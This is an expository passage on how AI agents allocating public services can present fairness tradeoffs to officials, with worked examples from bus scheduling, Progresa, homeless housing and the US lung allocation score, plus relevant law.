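$$W(\text{chosen})\ \ge\ q\,\tilde W(\text{chosen})\ \ge\ q\,\tilde W(\text{best})\ \ge\ q^2\,W(\text{best}).$$

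If $q$ is 0.9, the choice is at most 19% worse than the best candidate, but if $q$ is 0.7, it can be 51% worse. The limit doesn't cover good plans that the language model never wrote.

Nobody used the system to decide real calls, and the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially because ARMMAN had too few calls to measure their effects well. A health worker may not know what choosing "Nash" would do to anyone's calls. They could choose more easily if the system showed them candidates A, B and C with the results for each group.

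### A short menu of plans

An agent can offer officials a small portfolio of plans like those in the previous section, since it can't show them every possible plan. For any α, at least one plan in the portfolio achieves at least a share β of the highest possible score.

Kim and colleagues start at a high α, close to strict priority for the worst-off, and find the best plan. They then lower α until that plan can no longer guarantee the share β, find the best plan for the new α, and continue until α reaches zero. They can start at a finite α even though α has no upper limit. With two districts and α above 1, the generalized mean is at most $2^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ times the smaller number of trips. At α = 6 this factor is about 1.15, so the best plan for α = 6 achieves at least 87% of the best score for any higher α.

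The number of plans grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\beta)},$$

where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest benefit anyone can get in one step. Raising the guarantee from 80% to 95% makes this limit about four times as large. In three experiments, however, Kim and colleagues never needed more than ten plans. The table gives results for ARMMAN's calls and for a simulated natural disaster in which 12 clusters of neighbourhoods needed aid. The percentages are for the least favourable α.

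| Plans in the portfolio | Health calls, share of best score | Optimisations needed | Disaster aid, share of best score | Optimisations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 2 | 70.6% | 2 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 7 | 90.4% | 9 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 30 | 100% | 62 |

Five plans picked at random guaranteed only about 63% in either case. The main drawback is computing time, because each optimisation may require training a new policy. A method that used only five optimisations reached 98.2% for the health calls and 92.1% for disaster aid.

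For the health calls, one plan is within 8% of the best for every α, so officials may have little to discuss. With only one plan for disaster aid, someone could get a result 29% below the best by their own standard, so officials should see at least two plans.

A short menu is harder to guarantee if officials also disagree about the weights of several separate aims. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) gives an upper limit for $N$ aims that a planner wants to minimise, such as different groups' travel costs:

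$$N\left(\frac{12\,\ln(4Nu/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{N-1}.$$

Here ε is the permitted shortfall, and $u$ is the largest ratio between the values of any two aims. If $u$ is 10 and ε is 10%, the limit is about 1,600 plans for two aims and more than two million for three. Real problems may need far fewer, but an agent can't guarantee a short list in advance. It could first ask officials which weights they would rule out.

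A portfolio can also leave out the plans that people want. Six of the nine councillors want 80 or 33 hours for the dense district, and neither is in the bus agency's portfolio of 100, 50 and 20. The agent should therefore let councillors ask for other splits and see the results in the same format.

### What past decisions suggest

An agent could also try to infer officials' priorities from their past decisions. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a method for this and applies it to Progresa, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997.

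A programme can put a household first because it would benefit more or because the programme gives its welfare more weight. Suppose an official is indifferent between giving a grant to household A, whose consumption would rise by 20%, and household B, whose consumption would rise by 10%. If consumption is all that matters, the official is giving A half the weight of B.

Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much different households benefited. Mexico had chosen at random which villages would join early, so they could compare 320 early villages with 186 later ones. They then assumed that household $i$'s place in the ranking depended on

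$$w_i\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij}+a\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the household's weight, $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the programme's effect on outcome $j$ (consumption, child sickness or missed school), $b_j$ is the value of that outcome and $a$ is the value of paying the household whatever the effects. Finally, they looked for the values that made the programme's actual ranking most likely. To separate weights from benefits, they had to assume that some details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect how much a household benefits but not its weight. Otherwise they could have explained any ranking with weights alone.

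Progresa ranked indigenous households much higher than similar non-indigenous ones. Indigenous households also benefited much more, and there is good evidence that this explains most of their priority. After accounting for the larger benefits, the researchers found that the ranking implied a weight about 17% lower for indigenous households (11.7% in an earlier version, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, 2022). But the difference became positive when they measured consumption in pesos instead of on a log scale, or looked only at who qualified instead of the full ranking, so there isn't good evidence that the programme disfavoured them.

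The researchers also asked 429 residents of Mexico in 2023 how they would set priorities. The residents gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, as did the government's revised 2003 ranking. If the original programme had followed the residents' preferences, average consumption would have been about 1.4% higher and children would have missed about 4% fewer school days. These averages would have changed little, but the recipients would have changed a good deal, with indigenous households getting much higher priority. Officials who saw only the averages might think the choice of weights hardly mattered.

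Inferred weights can differ from what officials wanted. Officials may have misjudged who would benefit, and in this case they drew up the ranking before the study had measured the benefits. The analysis may also leave out something that mattered. For example, if a programme is racially biased but the analyst leaves out race, the bias can look like a preference for a certain income level. A ranking can also come from a political bargain that nobody involved considers fair.

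Progresa's ranking was a statistical prediction of which households were poor. Households whose head had finished middle school ranked lower, and the method attributes part of this to a lower weight on their welfare. But the designers may have used education only because it helps predict income. If an agent treated that weight as the government's preference, it might rank an educated family lower even when it knew the family was poor.

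It is therefore safer for an agent to present what it infers as a question. The bus agent could tell the council that last year's timetable gave up 1,600 trips in the dense district for 400 in the outlying one, and ask whether the council intended this. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) calls such an analysis a "value audit" and suggests that civil society groups could also do one, for example on a vaccine distribution plan, and bring the results to a public hearing.

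### A one-page decision note

The agent can put all this to the council in a short note. In this example, the local details are invented:

> How should the agency divide 100 weekly bus-hours between the dense and outlying districts from 1 April? The council's instruction, "efficient and equitable service", does not settle this. Please decide by 15 March.

| Hours, dense / outlying | Weekly trips, dense | Weekly trips, outlying | Total |
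|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 3,200 (+800) | 200 (−200) | 3,400 (+600) |
| 60 / 40 (now) | 2,400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| 50 / 50 | 2,000 (−400) | 500 (+100) | 2,500 (−300) |
| 33 / 67 | 1,320 (−1,080) | 670 (+270) | 1,990 (−810) |

> The council can choose any other split. The highest total is 4,000 trips, with no buses in the outlying district, and the most equal result is 800 trips in each district. The 80 / 20 split would halve service in the outlying district, where about 120 people without a car ride every week. The 33 / 67 split would cut the dense district's service by 45%, and rush-hour buses there would probably be too full to pick everyone up. The agency counted passengers in the outlying district for only two weeks, so an hour of service there may yield 7 to 14 trips instead of 10. At 14, the district would lose 280 trips under the 80 / 20 split, and the total would rise by 520 instead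 of 600. New passengers in the dense district may take a year to appear, but the outlying district would lose its buses on the first day. The agency doesn't know how many people would lose a job. If the council does not decide, the current timetable continues until 30 April, and the council must then vote to extend it.

The note doesn't mention α or the Gini coefficient, because councillors can compare trips without them. It gives the full range so that nobody mistakes the four options for the only ones. It also separates doubts about facts, which a longer passenger count could reduce, from the choice of values. The warning about new passengers reflects what happened in Houston, where the cuts were immediate and ridership grew less than some had hoped.

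### How presentation can steer the choice

Even an accurate note can influence the decision. Compared with the current timetable, the 80/20 split "raises ridership by 21%" and "halves the outlying district's trips". A councillor who reads only the first statement will probably like the plan more than one who reads only the second. The choice of baseline also matters, because the current timetable looks like a loss of 1,200 trips when compared with the highest possible total.

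An experiment on homeless services shows that even a simple score can change people's decisions. As Pokharel and colleagues describe it, Kube and colleagues (2022) asked 458 online participants to act as caseworkers and choose one household from each of ten pairs. Some participants saw only the households' details and requests. Others also saw a model's rating of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, given as low, medium or high. The ratings nudged undecided participants towards lower-risk households and strengthened the leanings of those who already favoured one kind of household.

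A risk rating can also leave out how much support would lower the risk, which is what a caseworker most needs to know. Suppose housing support would cut one household's risk of homelessness from 60% to 45% and another's from 20% to 15%. The support would reduce the first household's risk by three times as much, even though the second household would be more likely to stay housed. An agent that shows a risk score should therefore show the risk with and without support.

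Conversation can also steer people. In *Biased AI Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues had people complete political tasks, including dividing a city budget, while they talked with a language model. When the model had a liberal or conservative bias, people's decisions moved towards that bias, whichever party they supported. Councillors may ask an agent follow-up questions, and its answers could favour one option even if the written note is balanced.

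To limit this influence, a public body should decide on the format before it knows which option the format would favour. Every note could then include current practice, both ends of the range and any plan an official has requested, with gains and losses shown as both numbers and percentages. Ordinary software can fill in the table from the calculations, so the language model writes only the explanation. A second model from another developer can draft its own explanation from the same table, and a member of staff can check where the two differ.

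Officials can also write down what matters most to them before they see any score or recommendation. If a councillor first writes that no district should lose more than a quarter of its service and then votes for 80 / 20, colleagues can ask what changed. The councillor may have learned something from the figures or been swayed by the wording. If the council wants a recommendation from the agent, the agent should give it after this step and state the weights behind it.

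The agency can also test the note. Suppose it shows 200 staff the same options, but half read about the gain in total trips first and half read about the outlying district's loss first. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second choose 80 / 20, the order is probably affecting the choice, and the agency should rewrite the note before the council sees it. Nine councillors are too few for such a test, but they can receive the options in different orders.

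## Who may set the weights, and how is it done?

A decision note helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to decide. In the bus example, that is the council, but a scheduler probably writes the agent's instructions. A scheduler can choose which vehicle runs on which route but has no authority to halve a district's service, either directly or through an agent.

| Possible principal | What they can usually settle | Where their authority stops |
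|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software works | Residents have given it no mandate |
| Caseworker | The facts of a case, and whatever discretion the rules leave | Priorities for everyone else's cases |
| Agency head | Rules within the powers a statute grants | Anything the statute or the budget forbids |
| Legislature | Aims, eligibility and money | Constitutional limits; it rarely sets exact weights |
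| Affected public | Who governs, through elections; it can also comment and sue | Direct orders to the agent |

In most cases, a member of staff who has no authority to issue a rule to colleagues by memo also has no authority to issue it to an agent in a prompt. A caseworker may decide that one family's eviction is urgent, but has no power to tell 50 offices that eviction takes priority over low income. Typing that rule into the prompt of an agent that serves all 50 offices would have the same effect as sending the memo.

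Political influence can also bypass the rules. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles. One said that when a politician calls about a client, staff have to act, whatever the client's vulnerability score. A council can vote to put a group of households first, but an agent should not treat a councillor's call about one household as a new weight, because the council has not voted for it.

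### Choices hidden in a purchase

The vendor has the weakest claim to set the weights but often sets them. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that agencies tend to buy machine-learning systems much as they buy equipment. Choices about what a model predicts and which errors are acceptable are then made without the expert reasoning and public participation that people expect when an agency makes policy. They wanted agencies to treat these choices as policy and to buy systems whose assumptions staff can see and challenge.

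Suppose a benefits office compares two fraud-detection products on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Product A flags 200 claims and catches 80 of the wrong ones. Product B flags 100 and catches 60. If the office scores bids by the number of wrong claims caught, it will buy A, which catches 20 more but also subjects 80 more honest claimants to a check. The purchasing officer who wrote the scoring sheet has then decided how many honest claimants the office may check for each wrong claim it catches.

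An agency can consult the public on only the software settings that change who gets what, since it couldn't consult on every setting. A sensitivity analysis will identify these settings, and the agency can require the vendor to keep them adjustable.

### The law in late 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Such systems need risk management, logs and human oversight, and a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation dated 8 July postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU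 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). An agent that divides bus-hours between districts probably falls outside this category, because it does not judge any individual's eligibility.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as a person's access to housing or critical government services. Federal agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind states or cities, which run many of the services where agents would allocate places.

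American rulemaking law gives the public a more direct say. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, but has a large exemption for rules about benefits, grants and contracts. The federal health department waived that exemption in 1971 and reclaimed it in early 2025, although separate laws still require comment on some programmes, such as Medicare. State law can be stricter, and a court relied on it to strike down Arkansas's home-care algorithm. Whether people can comment on a set of weights may therefore depend on which level of government runs the service.

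The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity between groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. They cannot pass this duty to a vendor. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police.

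The duty concerns how a body decides, so a council that properly considered the effect on older residents could still cut the outlying district's buses. Poverty and place of residence are not protected characteristics, though they often go together with characteristics that are.

None of these laws says how much total benefit a public body should give up for a fairer spread.

### The American lung score

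The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US transplant policy under federal oversight, has put its priorities for lungs into published percentages. For each donated lung, it ranks candidates by

$$S=\sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the candidate's rating from 0 to 1 on one attribute and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. The weights add up to 100. The 2026 figures come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

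| Part of the score | Weight from 2023 | Weight from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over a year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage: blood type, antibodies and height, equally | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access: under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Patient access: has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
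| Placement efficiency: distance between the hospitals | 10 | 15 |

"Placement efficiency" means easier logistics, a much narrower idea than total benefit. Survival after a transplant comes closer to that.

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network's lung committee arrived at the 2023 weights. The old system sorted candidates into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age before ranking them within each class. A very ill candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a much healthier one 249 miles away. Analysts worked out, for the first time, which weights would come closest to reproducing the old order for adult donors. Proximity accounted for 81%, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%.

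The committee then asked people what they wanted, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two aims at a time and say how much more important one is. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as later survival, later survival three times as important as distance, and urgency three times as important as distance. These answers conflict, since the first two imply that urgency is six times as important as distance. The method finds a compromise by taking the geometric mean of each aim's comparisons, including a 1 for the comparison with itself:

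$$\text{urgency }(1\cdot 2\cdot 3)^{1/3}\approx 1.82,\quad \text{survival }\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot 3\right)^{1/3}\approx 1.14,\quad \text{distance }\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 1\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.48 .$$

Divided by their sum, these become weights of about 53%, 33% and 14%.

The network invited patients, professionals and the public to take part, and 196 people did. Overall, they favoured children, survival before and after a transplant, and candidates whose biology makes them hard to match. Respondents ranked logistics low, except those from the organisations that recover and place organs. The group was small and self-selected, so a few dozen more respondents from those organisations could have moved the average noticeably.

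The committee used the answers as a starting point. It had statisticians simulate four sets of weights, including one with 40% on distance and another with 40% on biological disadvantage. Participants had complained that one year was too short a period for measuring survival after a transplant, so the committee extended it to five years after checking that the predictions were about as reliable. It then simulated six more sets, with 10%, 15% or 20% on distance and with urgency weighted either the same as post-transplant survival or twice as heavily. Waiting-list deaths fell in all six. MDedge reports that simulated deaths fell by 36–47%, with the largest falls where distance had less weight and post-transplant survival had more.

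Researchers at MIT also drew tradeoff curves, which showed that raising the weight for children above 30% would not help them further. The curves let the committee ask how much more urgent an adult's case would have to be to outrank a child's. For candidates aged 12 or over, the final formula gives an answer. If a candidate can expect to live $d$ days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency points are

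$$25\cdot\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}.$$

Being under 18 is worth 20 points. An adult expected to live only about 24 more days would score the same as an otherwise identical 15-year-old who is sure to survive the year. A committee can debate this comparison more easily than a weight of "20%".

According to OPTN, the public commented on the score in August and September 2021, the board approved it that December, and it took effect on 9 March 2023.

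### What changed after the launch

Transplants soon fell among people with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors. Neeraj Sinha explains in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the old rules had given priority to candidates with the donor's own blood type, and that the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing that priority. The network rescaled the blood-type points in September 2023. Early results were otherwise good, with more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to analyses cited in the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026).

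The next dispute was about staff who did not follow the ranking. Organ procurement organisations sometimes offer a lung out of sequence, for instance when working through a long list of distant hospitals would take hours. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked a rise in this practice to the new score. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). The board asked the lung committee for changes that would shorten journeys, making the list easier to follow.

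On 17 November 2025, 12 committee members recommended no change for now. Nine of them chose a 15% weight for placement efficiency as a fallback in case the board insisted on a change, and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to two (OPTN board summary, 2025). The new weights took effect in May 2026.

Moving from 10% to 15% sounds modest, but the network also changed the scale that converts distance into points. The formulas in the policy give these results:

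| Distance from donor, nautical miles | Points, 2023 score | Points, 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.75 |

A candidate 1,000 miles away used to be about 1.25 points behind one 400 miles away and is now nine points behind. Suppose the nearer candidate is sure to survive the year and the two are otherwise identical. Under the 2023 score, the distant candidate matched the nearer one if they could expect to live 275 days without a transplant, but under the new score that expectation has to fall to about 102 days. Most of this difference comes from the new curve, which the text of the board's resolution doesn't mention, although it does mention the 15%. An agent told only to "give distance 15%" would have to choose the curve itself.

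Taking the five points proportionally from the other weights was also a choice. Sinha wants the board to reverse the change, but suggests taking all five points from the priority for children if the board keeps the 15%.

The board had a serious argument that published weights don't protect patients if staff bypass the list, and HRSA said that out-of-sequence offers had affected about 90% of waiting patients. In the simulations, the chosen option shortened journeys by about 100 miles and raised waiting-list deaths only slightly, within the margin of error. Out-of-sequence offers had recently declined, but board members worried that the decline might last only while people were watching.

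The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) replied that such offers had returned to their earlier level before the vote and that nobody had shown that the weights caused them. It also objected that the board had used an emergency procedure without completing the modelling the committee wanted. Two transplant directors commented that hospitals unwilling to travel can already decline distant lungs. The simulations suggested that children and short candidates, who are disproportionately women, would receive slightly fewer transplants. A later study in *CHEST*, reported by Respiratory Therapy, found that the change affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates.

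The critics are more convincing on the evidence, particularly since six months passed between the emergency vote and the change. But the board had the authority to choose, and it limited the damage a mistake could do. The OPTN told hospitals what had changed in its notice *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, staff monitor the effects by blood type, height and age, and the measure expires after twelve months unless the board renews it. The public could comment only after the change had taken effect, as the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained, and the comment period ran until early July 2026.

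### Asking the people affected

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, let people vote through models of their preferences. A Pittsburgh non-profit needed to decide which charity should receive each donation of surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would choose, either by comparing pairs of charities or by writing rules. For each donation, every model ranked the charities, and a points system called the Borda count combined the rankings.

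Suppose three charities are eligible: one nearby, one in a poor area and one large. Each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Two volunteers put the nearby charity first and the one in the poor area second. Two recipient organisations put the one in the poor area first and the large one second, and one member of staff puts the one in the poor area first and the nearby one second. The charity in the poor area wins with eight points to the nearby one's five. If each volunteer's vote counts three times, because volunteers do the driving, the nearby charity wins by 13 to 12. With voting, people don't have to agree on one formula, but somebody still has to decide how much each group's vote counts.

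Lee and colleagues found that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the combined algorithm distributed food more fairly. It also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions. A project this small can give each participant much attention, which would be harder in a city with 100,000 applicants.

The Los Angeles interviews show that experts may not agree even when they see the options. The county had about 75,000 homeless people and about 22,000 permanent homes, most of them occupied. Johnston and colleagues showed the policymakers two versions of an AI system for assigning housing. One gave racial groups supportive housing at equal rates, and the other equalized their rates of leaving homelessness. On past data, either version would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness.

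Giving groups equal shares conflicts with giving them equal outcomes whenever the groups face different obstacles. Suppose 60 homes are available for two groups of 100 homeless people. In group A, 50% of people leave homelessness if they aren't given a home and 90% do if they are. In group B, the rates are 20% and 80%. If each group gets 30 homes, 62 people leave homelessness in A and 38 in B. For the same number to leave in each group, about 52, B would have to get 54 of the 60 homes.

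The policymakers disagreed about which version was better. One preferred equal access to housing because historical bias in the data could distort predicted outcomes. Another pointed out that not everybody needs permanent supportive housing. They also disagreed about whether to tell people their place in the queue, since a wrong estimate could break a client's trust. Only two of the 13 had been homeless, so a wider group might have seen the options differently.

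### When preferences shift

These methods assume that people have weights to report. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by asking 20 Americans to choose between kidney patients and explain their reasoning. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a factor mattered. One of them first dismissed patients' future working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information might change their answers.

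Most participants said that weighting the patients' features described their thinking well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Half used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. One participant, for example, cared whether a patient had dependants but not whether there were one or two. Suppose that person would choose a parent over a childless patient expected to live up to five years longer. A weighted sum that captures this makes each child worth five years, so it also gives a parent of three a ten-year advantage over a parent of one, although the participant would give none. Others counted a patient's dependants only if they were young, or ignored small differences in waiting time.

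A more flexible model could fit such rules, but it would not show which answer to use when someone changes their mind. A person who has thought of a new reason may now have a better-considered view, so an agency should not average the two answers as if they differed only by random error. It can instead let people discuss cases, show them the allocations their weights would produce, and then ask again. The interviews involved few people and no real patients, but they are a good reason to treat survey weights as the lung committee did, as input to a decision that someone accountable makes and can revise.

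### When the weights look unlawful

An agent may receive weights that conflict with a law or an instruction from a higher authority. Suppose the scheduler asks for 80 hours in the dense district and 20 in the outlying one, but a council resolution guarantees every district 30 hours. The agent should show the scheduler the resolution and not publish the 80/20 timetable. It can prepare a 70/30 version for approval. If nobody is sure whether the resolution is still in force, the agent can run 70 hours in the dense district and 20 in the outlying one, which are acceptable either way, and hold back the other ten until the agency's lawyer answers.

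If an instruction is plainly unlawful, such as one to deduct points for an applicant's religion, the agent should refuse to apply it, explain why and refer it to a responsible official. The agent should not quietly substitute a weight it prefers, because officials would wrongly believe their rule was being applied.

Most legal objections are less clear-cut. ISHLT argues that giving distance more weight conflicts with a federal rule that where a patient lives should affect access as little as possible. The board presumably thought the change was consistent with its duties. An agent that ranks lung candidates has no authority to overrule the board on a question that lawyers could argue either way. It should apply the adopted score and report the concern.

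A weight chosen to make an allocation fairer can still be unlawful. Rodolfa and colleagues narrowed gaps between groups by giving each group its own cut-off score. If an American public body did this with racial groups, it would be classifying people by race, which courts subject to their strictest review. An agent could calculate how much such cut-offs would narrow the gap, but a lawyer should review the plan before anyone uses it.

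### A record that an applicant can use

People can contest a decision only if they know how the agency reached it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. Reasons can be detailed. In the lung system, for example, transplant hospitals can download a report that breaks each candidate's score into its parts.

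For an applicant refused rent support, a useful record would contain:

- the rule and weights in force that day, and who approved them;
- each fact the agent used, and where it came from;
- the applicant's score and the cut-off;
- any gap in the instructions that the agent filled, and how;
- the name of the official responsible, and how to appeal.

Suppose the applicant scored 41 and the cut-off was 43. The record is missing an eviction notice that she sent in last week, which would have added five points. A caseworker can correct that in minutes. If every fact is right but she thinks eviction should count for more than low income, the caseworker cannot help. She can look up in the record which body adopted the weights, then raise it with her councillor or, if the council skipped a required consultation, go to court.

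The agent has to save this information when it decides, because a language model's later explanation may not give the real reason. If the model itself made the judgment, the agency should also keep the model's exact instructions and version, so that a reviewer can rerun the case with one fact changed.

Openness can encourage people to exaggerate. Some of the Los Angeles policymakers said that applicants and case managers exaggerate answers because they know a higher score leads to housing. An agency can reduce this by giving points for things it can verify, such as a court's eviction notice, and publishing those weights in full. Keeping the weights secret would not stop exaggeration by people whose case managers already know how the score works, and it would put everyone else at a disadvantage.
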